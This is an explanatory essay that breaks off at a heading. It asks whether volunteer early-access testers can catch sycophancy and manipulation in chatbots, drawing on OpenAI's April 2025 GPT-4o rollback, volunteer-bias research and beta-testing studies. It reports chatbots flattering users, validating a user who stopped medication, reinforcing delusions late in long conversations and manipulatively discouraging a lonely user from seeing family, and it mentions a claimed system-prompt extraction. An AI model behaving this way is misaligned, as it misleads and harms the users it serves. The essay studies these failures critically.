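# Can Self-Selected Early-Access Testers Detect Flattery and Manipulation in AI Models?

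## What early-access testers are asked to find

Companies that build AI chatbots usually give a new model to a smaller group first, called the early-access cohort, and hope these users will run into faults that automated tests missed. The usual automated test, an offline evaluation, runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and scores the responses. This works well for arithmetic or code, but less well for a model's manner, such as whether it praises too easily or steers people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Faults of this kind can feel pleasant to the user and may do no visible damage for weeks.

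Whether early testers can detect flattery and manipulation became a pressing question in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), proposed, among other remedies, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models before launch and give direct feedback. Such volunteers are keen and plentiful, but they are also the people who most wanted the new model, so they may be the least likely to complain that it is too nice.

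### Who tests a model before release

At least five kinds of people try models early, and they arrive by different routes.

Opt-in testers are self-selected, because the company announces a programme and whoever is curious enough applies. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users* describes such a programme at the security-software company ESET, which let anyone download the unfinished product and used no special criteria to pick among them. In that study's terms, alpha testers are typically employees and beta testers are the first users outside the company, so OpenAI's "alpha" volunteers would ordinarily count as beta testers.

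Companies choose the outsiders they invite to test their models. OpenAI uses external red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. It also has experienced model designers on its staff spend time with each new model in what it informally calls "vibe checks". These designers are unusual users because they know the company's written account of how its models should behave, but they take part because of their jobs.

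Then there are ordinary users in an A/B test. The company assigns some of them to the new version and leaves the others on the old one, and nobody volunteers. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between responses and their patterns of use. (Some self-selection creeps back in here, since only people who feel like it click a thumb.)

Finally, companies or their contractors recruit paid raters and choose which responses they judge. Developers use these ratings for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of response they rate highly. If raters like praise, this training can make the model give more praise.

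Only the volunteers who opt in are fully self-selected, though the distinction is not sharp, because an invited expert can decline and a rater has at some point applied for the work. Blanck et al. (1992), writing about psychological research, cautioned that people's freedom to choose whether to participate is often hazy and may significantly affect who ends up in the sample. The distinction still matters, because if a company's staff and its A/B test fail to catch a flattering model, that is no evidence about what volunteers would have noticed.

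### Flattery, manipulation and slow-emerging traits

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a woman writes that she read her teenage son's diary and quoted it at him during a row, and asks whether she went too far. The model responds that she acted out of love and that any caring parent would have done the same. The response contains no factual error that anyone could look up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image, whether or not it agrees with a stated claim. If the woman had written "I think I did something wrong", the same response would still have flattered her, even though it contradicted what she said.

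Testers who rely on a gushing tone to spot sycophancy could easily miss a model that calmly agrees with everything. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants in its experiment rated high-sycophancy chatbots more than two standard deviations above low-sycophancy ones on uncritical agreement, but less than half a standard deviation above them on excitement.

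Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot that he plans to use it less and see more of his brother. The chatbot responds that his brother has let him down before, and that nobody else will listen to him at two in the morning. Any influence this has comes from exploiting his loneliness, not from helping him decide whether to see his brother. Flattery does not always steer the user toward something, and a manipulative response can be unpleasant. But the two can overlap, and users do not always separate them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites experiments in which people perceived excessive agreement from a very friendly chatbot as inauthentic or manipulative.

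Flattery and manipulation can emerge slowly, sometimes over a long conversation. A model might correct a user in its third response but go along with him by the sixtieth, when his own views make up much of the text it is responding to. Memory of earlier conversations may have a similar effect. OpenAI reported that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

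In other cases the model behaves the same way throughout, and the effect on the user builds up over weeks. One reassuring response about a quarrel probably does little, but two months of them might leave someone less interested in what friends have to say. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is named after such an effect, which a tester who has the model for three days can't observe.

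The trait may also appear with only a few users. The Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied thought that isolated people and people with mental health problems were most at risk of an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot's validation, and a small cohort may include hardly any such people. In other cases, every user encounters the trait but no single conversation reveals it. For example, two flatmates might each describe the same argument to the model and be assured that the other is at fault, without seeing each other's conversations. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed that social sycophancy is hard for users or developers to assess from an individual query because personal questions have no known right answer.

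### Five conditions for detection

Early-access testers can keep a bad trait out of the public release only if one of them encounters the trait, recognises it, objects to it and reports it, and the developer acts on the report. A hypothetical tester, Marek, owns a bakery with a business partner and signs up for early access to a model that agrees too much.

Marek may never encounter the problem. If he spends his two weeks converting recipes and fixing spreadsheet formulas, he gives the model little to flatter, and he sends in a very positive and quite accurate report on how it handles spreadsheets.

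Suppose instead that Marek pastes in an angry letter to his partner, and the model calls it firm but fair. He agrees, so he has no reason to think anything is wrong. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used a high-sycophancy and a low-sycophancy chatbot with no hint about whether the two differed, and half of them noticed no difference. One said that people stuck in their own heads don't notice. Yet when the researchers asked about overly agreeable chatbots in real life, a dozen participants described ones that had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing. The study is small, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people spot sycophancy more easily over long use, or once someone has told them what to look for.

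People who suspect flattery can test for it. Noshin and colleagues analysed posts and comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit and found that some users proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether the model would push back. Others put the same prompt to a rival model, compared one release with another, or pretended to be a different person. Marek could likewise paste in his letter as though he were the partner who received it, but he would think of doing so only if he were already suspicious.

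He might also recognise the flattery and not object, because he has had a bad month and likes having someone on his side. Noshin and colleagues found that users facing trauma, mental health struggles or isolation often seek affirmation from chatbots. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't use chatbots for health and relationship advice, found that participants who were favourable to AI in general tended to value its validation, while one who was very negative about AI complained that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear". That pattern is worrying if most volunteers are favourable to AI. However, one participant who called chatbots "pandering" and another who compared them to a "yes man" also valued them as an affirming place to vent.

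If Marek does object to the flattery, he still has to report it. The feedback form is for bugs, and "it was too kind about my letter" doesn't seem like one. He might click thumbs-down without a comment, and then the company can't tell whether he was objecting to flattery or a slow response.

If the baker writes out his whole complaint, the developer will read it alongside several hundred favourable ratings, with a launch date already set. Somebody then has to decide that one tester's unease outweighs the ratings and the schedule. If nobody does, the model will be released with the trait even though the cohort found it.

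So the release of a flattering model does not by itself show which condition failed. Volunteers may differ from other users. People in general may like agreeable models, in which case a random sample of users would also have approved this one. Or testers may have complained and the developer released the model anyway. Recruiting different testers would help only in the first case.

### What is known about volunteers

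Psychologists have long worried about volunteers because so many of their experiments depend on them. The classic source is *The Volunteer Subject* (1975) by Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow. Rosnow and Rosenthal later restated its findings in *People studying people* (1997), where they defined volunteer bias as the systematic error that results when volunteers respond differently than the general population would.

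They illustrate it with a postal survey of fruit growers for which, unusually, the true answer was available. The size of the bias is

bias = P × (V − N)

where P is the proportion of the population that did not respond, V is the average among those who did, and N is the average among those who did not. After the first mailing, 300 of 3,116 growers had replied. They owned 456 trees on average and the others owned 315, so the bias was 0.90 × 141, or about 127 trees, on a true average of 329. Two more mailings brought in less eager growers and cut the bias to 56.

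For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and a few thousand volunteer testers, P is practically 1. The bias is then the whole difference between volunteers and everyone else, and recruiting twice as many volunteers of the same sort does not reduce it. Researchers usually cannot calculate the bias because they don't have N, the reactions of people who did not volunteer. An AI company can get at least a rough value for N from an A/B test.

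Of the ways volunteers differ from other people, their need for social approval is the most relevant to flattery. Of 19 studies that Rosnow and Rosenthal tallied, 58 percent found that volunteers had a significantly higher need for approval, and none found a significant difference in the other direction. They add that people with a high need for approval are more easily influenced, and predict that an experiment on volunteers would exaggerate the power of a propaganda message. Volunteer testers may therefore enjoy a model's praise more than most people would and be slower to criticise the company that gave them access.

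I would not lean on that step very hard.

In the same tally, volunteers were better educated and, in research generally, less conforming, and both traits might make them sharper critics. Volunteers also tend to be overly accommodating to hints about what the researcher wants. A company that asks its testers to find fault is giving such a hint, and an obliging volunteer will find some. Rosnow and Rosenthal call the tally crude, and it counts significant results without measuring the size of the differences. The median correlation between volunteering on one occasion and on another was 0.80 when the task was the same but 0.42 when it was different, so the traits of people who sign up for psychology experiments are an uncertain guide to the traits of people who sign up to test chatbots.

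### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis being tested is that volunteers miss flattery because they like it. The rival hypothesis is that enthusiasts are harder to please than other users because they have tried more products and expect more of each new one.

Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, built a model of early buyers that accommodates both. Each customer has some attraction to a product before buying it and forms a view of its quality afterwards. The correlation between the two is ρ, and the expected error in the first round of reviews is

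bias = ρ × r × g

where g is how far the early buyers' average attraction exceeds everyone's, and r is the spread of opinion about quality divided by the spread of attraction. If ρ is positive, early reviews are too kind. Li and Hitt give the example of computer games, whose first buyers tend to be devoted fans who tolerate the defects of a "beta" version. If ρ is negative, early reviews are too harsh, as may happen with some commercial software whose early adopters are very sensitive to defects. Being early does not settle the sign.

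Evidence for the rival view comes from people who rate many products. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research: How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings*, report that more experienced buyers tend to select better products, come to expect higher quality and so rate more stringently. The underlying study, *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, used film ratings from IMDb and MovieLens and measured experience by the number of ratings a person had posted. But strictness about films may not carry over to flattery. An enthusiast who has tried a dozen chatbots could mark one down for clumsy code and still enjoy being flattered about his business plan.

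The hypothesis also requires volunteers to object less than other users would to the same model, so showing that people in general like praise would not establish it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, and in one of their studies a positive attitude to AI strengthened the effect of sycophancy on people's belief that they were in the right. But none of the traits they measured, including attitude to AI, significantly changed how much people preferred the sycophantic responses. Even the general liking for praise is in some doubt, since participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the baseline version.

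## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. By then the company's staff, a small number of users in an A/B test and the general public had all tried it, and their reactions differed. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own account, published on 2 May, and from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The latter draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI staff called the withdrawn version HH and the earlier version that replaced it GG.

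### How OpenAI trained the update

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. They started with a base model, which had learned to predict text, and trained it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses and training it towards the high-scoring ones.

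OpenAI listed several reward signals that go into the score, including whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Clicks sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy.

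A small calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose that

score = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs

where w is the weight on users' clicks. Marek the baker pastes in his angry letter. A candid response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The two responses tie when w is one third. Now suppose that w starts at zero and two proposed changes each raise it by 0.2. An engineer who tests either change alone will find that the candid response still wins. With both changes in place the flattering response wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and the training then favours flattery whenever a similar prompt comes up. OpenAI wrote that its changes had each looked beneficial individually and may have tipped the scales in combination, which is at least consistent with this picture. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a blunter diagnosis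 from inside the company, that the teams had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that this model's reward was too easy to increase. He thought reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. He also wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, whereas frustration is an obvious reason to click thumbs-down. He quoted the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. That is nearly always the case on ChatGPT, where, for example, users rate the feedback on their own business plans.

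It is unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days before the company's long account, described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as though this were normal practice.

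GPT-4o was already learning from users' preferences before April. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked the model, so engineers kept using the choices in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. HH therefore probably exaggerated something GPT-4o had already been learning.

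The system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, and that it included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a post in which Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI could rewrite the prompt overnight, but it had to restore an earlier model to remove what the updated one had learned in training.

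### What each check found

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI's offline evaluations included tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. HH's results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

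The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by a malicious user, so a model that flatters a well-meaning user would pass them. OpenAI also tested responses to questions about suicide and health. It reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test that followed, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the test "seemed to indicate" that the few people who received the model liked it.

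The only negative result came from the "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH felt off. The two describe a version that tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms.

OpenAI now had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores and happy users because some of its experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the model, and said a week later that this was "the wrong call". Lambert has some sympathy, estimating that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check before release, nearly all favourable. He also notes that people who test models often sense something odd but can't say what. Researchers spend their careers trying to improve measurable scores, so they find it hard to overrule them on a hunch. Willison was less forgiving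 and called the decision to release the biggest miss of the affair.

Lambert was surprised by how many well-respected members of the AI community suspected that OpenAI had wanted a flattering model all along. He disagreed. He had talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several companies, and wrote that increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, where Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

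Both accounts could be right. If a company produces several candidate models that happen to differ in how much they flatter, and releases the one people return to most, it can select a more flattering model without intending to or even knowing it. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer its newly released version of GPT-4o, but that it could not yet say exactly how the responses differed.

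The incentive remained after HH. In October 2025 Turley told employees that a newer and safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "better use of user signals" in a later memo.

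### Whether OpenAI's staff recognised the flattery

The two main accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Some of its expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, reported that the Model Behavior team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss HH's sycophancy.

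According to OpenAI, the testers felt uneasy but could not name what bothered them, so they at best partly recognised the problem. According to the Times, they had named the problem and were discussing it among themselves. If the Times is right, the staff recognised the trait and objected to it, and OpenAI did not act.

Some of the conflict may come from the word "flagged", which could mean that no tester raised sycophancy or that nobody had told the testers to look for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the second meaning and reported that the testers had no explicit instructions about sycophancy. The Slack channel may also not have counted as hands-on testing, or the team's comments there may have reached the decision-makers only as "slightly off".

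Neither account is impartial. OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague, because ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse. The employees spoke months later, when the outcome was known and five wrongful-death lawsuits were under way, and people in that position tend to remember having been right. Still, three people recalled a specific channel with a specific purpose, and hindsight is less likely to produce that memory than a general sense of having worried. At least some of the staff probably recognized the problem at the time.

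The accounts agree that OpenAI released HH knowing that its expert testers had reservations. Adding volunteers would have given the company more qualitative reports like the ones it overruled, although independent complaints from fifty strangers might have been harder to set aside than those from a few colleagues.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". In the release notes, OpenAI described subtle changes that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

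Users started complaining right away. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model said it "has potential". DeepLearning.AI's item includes a user's made-up confession that he had saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats. The model reassured him that he had prioritised what mattered most to him. When another user complained that the model had become sycophantic, it praised his self-awareness. In a more serious case, the model told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

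When an editor at The Verge entered the same text about the medication, the model gave a more measured response. Chatbots give different responses to identical prompts, and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can add to the variation. A tester could therefore have entered a prompt that produced one of the weekend's most damning responses, received a sensible answer and moved on.

The people who caught HH had some advantages that a tester might lack. Several were trying to catch it flattering them. The Reddit users who submitted deliberately weak business ideas as a joke already knew what an honest response would look like, while a man who sincerely wants to open a cereal café may hear "has potential" as encouragement. The change was also abrupt, so regular users could compare Friday's ChatGPT with the one they had used all week. Once the screenshots began to circulate, everyone else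 knew what to look for.

OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and Altman conceded on X that the model "glazes too much", slang for lavishing praise. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would see it later that day.

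### Assigned users and vocal users

OpenAI assigned the people in its A/B test to HH, so self-selection can explain very little of why they liked it. Keen early users did not mislead the company by loving a flattering model. The test result is evidence that people in general like agreeable models, or at least come back to them.

OpenAI's measures did not separate liking a model from coming back to it very well. Someone may return daily because the model is useful, because it is pleasant, or because it ends every response with an offer to do more. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A person who enjoys a week of compliments might be sick of them by the second month or might come to depend on them, and a short test would give the same favourable result in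 both cases.

Users in the test could like a model on average that the public then ridiculed, because an average can hide a small group who strongly dislike it. If, again with invented numbers, 1,000 people receive the new version, 300 of them might use it one more day a week than before, while twenty daily users find it so irritating that they quit. The company's figures still improve, because it gains 300 days of use a week and loses 140. The twenty who quit may have written very perceptive complaints, but the usage figures reflect only the small loss from their leaving. When the same model goes to 500 million weekly users, the same 2 percent is ten million people, and some of them have large followings on X.

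Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH. These users cared enough about ChatGPT to spend a weekend posting about it, so their reaction suggests that enthusiasts do not always welcome flattery. This is evidence against the hypothesis that volunteers miss flattery because they like it. Li and Hitt's model predicts such a reaction when ρ is negative, meaning that the people most attracted to a product are also the hardest on its defects.

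It is not decisive, because vocal users are not a representative sample of enthusiasts either. They get noticed because they complain, and devoted users who enjoyed the new ChatGPT had little reason to post screenshots of it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of heavy users disliked HH.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model, and users protested until the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from X with the hashtag #keep4o, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Some posters wanted to keep the model because they valued a relationship they had built with it over long use. The hashtag attracted people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the number of posts is weak evidence of how common that wish was. Shortly before OpenAI retired the model for good, Quiroz-Gutierrez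 (2026) reported the company's figure that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day. That share is small, but by then GPT-4o was no longer the default and users had to select it.

Some devoted users ridiculed a flattering GPT-4o in April, and some campaigned for GPT-4o in August. They may have been different people, or the same people reacting to different degrees of warmth. Enthusiasm alone therefore does not predict how a volunteer will respond to flattery, and a cohort's judgment could depend heavily on which enthusiasts joined.

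### The version that OpenAI restored

After the rollback, a reporter at CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that she might be one in some metaphorical sense, but that there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. Judged against the replies in the weekend's screenshots, the problem had gone away.

OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced". Altman, however, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included GG, the March version to which the company had just returned. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. (DeepLearning.AI's item names a version from November 2024 as the replacement. That is probably a mistake, since the release notes describe reverting only the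 most recent update.)

GG had come out on 27 March, and OpenAI reported in its release notes that "early testers" found it better at understanding the implied intent behind their prompts, as well as slightly clearer and more concise. OpenAI did not identify these testers, and release notes are unlikely to include complaints, so some testers may have had reservations that were never published. Altman would soon call this same version sycophantic. A model that is good at working out what users hope to hear is also well placed to tell them that, and being flattered may feel to them much the same as being understood.

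In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from users who were amazed by their conversations with ChatGPT. These users felt that it understood them better than any person had and was explaining cosmic mysteries to them. Altman passed the emails on to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that the emails got the new behaviour "on our radar". GG appeared only at the end of that month, so many of the emails presumably concerned an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the change in ChatGPT to a series of updates.

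These correspondents reported the trait because they thought it was wonderful. As far as one can tell, they neither recognised it for what it was nor objected to it. Something similar had happened in 2024 with the red-teamers who had early access to a humanlike voice mode for ChatGPT. They said "thank you" to the chatbot more often and, when the testing ended, "I'll miss you". A company could learn quite a lot about manipulation or dependence from such messages if it read them with suspicion, but it will learn nothing about either if it reads them only as praise.

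OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. In the same month, OpenAI published a study with MIT in which the heaviest users fared worst. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that a proposal to encourage users to take breaks during very long sessions made no progress for months.

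The release notes list no new GPT-4o model between the rollback and the arrival of GPT-5 on 7 August, only a change to GPT-4o's instructions about generating images. If the notes are complete, GG stayed the default for about a hundred days after the rollback, and it may have been available in some form until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The Georgetown brief noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the sycophancy remained.

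*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT from autumn 2025. Another AI model played a trusting, open-minded user and began 14 conversations, most of them about conspiracy theories or experiences that suggested mania or psychosis. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns, and two graders scored each instance of a behaviour in the responses from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). GPT-4o averaged 1.66 points per turn for sycophancy, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5. It averaged 3.57 points for reinforcing delusions, by treating a delusional premise as true or adding pseudoscience of its own, compared with 1.06 for GPT-5.

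The audit was small and used a simulated user, and its two graders agreed only weakly on what counted as sycophancy (a correlation of 0.21). It is also an inference that the GPT-4o in the audit was still GG. Wu notes that since September ChatGPT had been able to switch sensitive conversations to a different model partway through, so some of the responses may not have come from GPT-4o. That would probably have made GPT-4o look better than it was.

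For anyone designing an early-access programme, the most useful result is that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were much alike in reinforcing delusions and escalating the emotional tone for the first few turns, but diverged starkly in the second half of the conversations. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o spent the first five turns calming the user down and even recommending professional help, then began escalating rapidly at around the seventh. A tester who sent this later GPT-4o only five messages on the same subject would have seen a model behaving responsibly, whereas HH's problem had been visible in a single response about soggy cereal.

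## Beta testers of ordinary software

Nobody volunteered to try HH before its release, so the GPT-4o episode leaves open what volunteers would have made of it. Companies that sell ordinary software have relied on volunteers for decades, largely on the theory that more testers find more bugs. Jiang, Scheibe and Nilakanta (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Public Beta Testing*, turned that theory into a formula by extending a standard model of software reliability. If a product has N undetected bugs when testing begins, the expected number left at the end is

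u = N × e^(−λXτ)

where X is the number of testers, τ is how long they test, and λ is the rate at which one tester finds a given bug. Suppose each tester has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a given bug on any one day. After 30 days, 100 testers will have missed about 74 percent of the bugs, and 1,000 testers only about 5 percent.

The formula has no separate term for testers who run into a bug without noticing it, notice it but don't mind, or report it to a company that does nothing. It also treats testers as independent and interchangeable. These simplifications are reasonable for a program that crashes, but they sometimes fail even with ordinary software.

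### Who volunteers

Volunteers who tested ESET's security software for Windows got it free, and possibly sooner than other customers. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users* started with 87,896 installations by these testers, from the second half of 2015, and 536,275 by regular users, from early 2016. Removing duplicates and installations by ESET's staff left 77,028 installations by testers to compare with 499,142 by regular users.

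The researchers had data on the hardware, operating system and country for nearly every installation, and an optional questionnaire asked about the user. In samples this large, almost any difference is statistically significant, so they also reported effect sizes. For averages they used Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For categories such as sex they used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the groups have the same mix) to 1 (the groups share no categories). A V of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

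| | Beta testers | Regular users | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 33.0 | 35.7 | d = 0.195 |
| Self-rated computer skill (1 to 6) | 4.46 | 4.18 | d = 0.200 |
| Belief that computers are safe (1 to 6) | 4.10 | 3.90 | d = 0.111 |
| Sex | mostly men | mostly men, but more women | V = 0.099 |
| IT technicians | more | fewer | V = 0.110 |
| Continent | more in Europe and South America | more in Asia, Africa and Oceania | V = 0.261 |

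Most of these differences are small. If ages followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen tester would be younger than a randomly chosen regular user only about 55 percent of the time. The testers' computers were no better than those of regular users, and slightly more testers had slow processors.

The exception was country, where testers and regular users differed. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018, author manuscript) lists the 15 most common countries in each group, and only six countries are on both lists. Iran accounted for 16 percent of regular users but 3 percent of testers, and the United States for 10 percent of regular users but 2 percent of testers. Mexico had the most testers but is not among the top 15 countries for regular users.

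The researchers nevertheless concluded that the testers represented regular users "reasonably well", mainly because hardly any type of user was missing. Of 42 combinations of age, sex and education, only two had no testers, and both were groups of women in their seventies. Only 52 regular users had a combination of hardware and operating system that no tester had. If a bug appears only on a certain kind of machine, one tester with that machine may be enough to find it. But if a company averages its testers' opinions of a chatbot's manner, the proportions matter a great deal, because a few sceptics among thousands of admirers will hardly change the average.

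The questionnaire is a weak point. Only 7.8 percent of testers and 5.6 percent of regular users answered any of it. The regular users who did filled in an optional form, in English, with no incentive except helping ESET improve its products, so the study was to some extent comparing volunteers with other volunteers. It may therefore understate how much testers differ from everybody else. The researchers found that people who answered had much the same computers as people who didn't, but this doesn't show that the two groups were alike in other ways.

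A bigger limitation here is that nobody measured how much people liked praise or how readily they forgave a product they had been eager to get. Two groups can match on age, sex and schooling and still differ widely in either. The closest measure of temperament was whether people clicked a link in the installer to see and change the installation folder. Only 2.6 percent of testers did, though that was more than twice the 1.1 percent of regular users. Testers may be a little more inclined to explore software, but this is weak evidence that they would question a compliment.

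Who the early users are can matter much more when testing whether people like a product. Cao, Koning and Nanda (2021), in *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments*, studied 5,742 start-ups that launched on Product Hunt, a website where technology enthusiasts discover and vote on new products. Nine in ten of its users were men. The researchers used each product's description to estimate how much it would appeal to women. In the six months before launch, the quarter of products with the most estimated appeal to women grew about as fast as the quarter with the least, but in the year after launch they grew 45 percent less.

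To test whether the audience was responsible, Cao and colleagues used the site's daily newsletter. When it featured an older product aimed at women, more women visited the site that day, for reasons unrelated to the new launches. On those days the gap in growth shrank towards zero. Some of this is probably word of mouth, since a product that few women see has few women to recommend it. But founders and investors also put less into products for women after launch, depending on who had visited the site that day, which fits the idea that they mistook a lopsided audience for a lack of demand. A company can count the women among its testers and correct for a shortage, but it has no similar figure for how much its testers enjoy being flattered.

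Companies have also had reasons to pick testers who like them. Dolan and Matthews (1993), in *Maximizing the utility of customer product testing*, analysed 21 beta programmes, studied four cases in depth, and advised companies to start with sophisticated customers they had good relations with, then add test sites over time. This is sensible advice for a product that may break, because such customers can describe a fault accurately and are unlikely to quit the test over one. With a flattering chatbot, the customer's goodwill could make a complaint less likely. Dolan and Matthews also recommended taking account of different market segments and keeping the test close to real use.

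The ESET researchers take a cautionary example from the same article. A software company in the 1990s tested its product at a single site and customised it so heavily to suit the testers there that the company could not market it to other institutions. The testers had apparently done everything asked of them.

Dolan and Matthews also saw beta tests as a way to promote sales. Jiang and colleagues calculated that testers' recommendations can increase a company's profit substantially, and that the gain is larger if the company recruits people who could use the product but can't afford it. A company that hopes its testers will recommend its product has an incentive to recruit enthusiasts, and perhaps to keep them happy during the test.

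### How leniently early users judge

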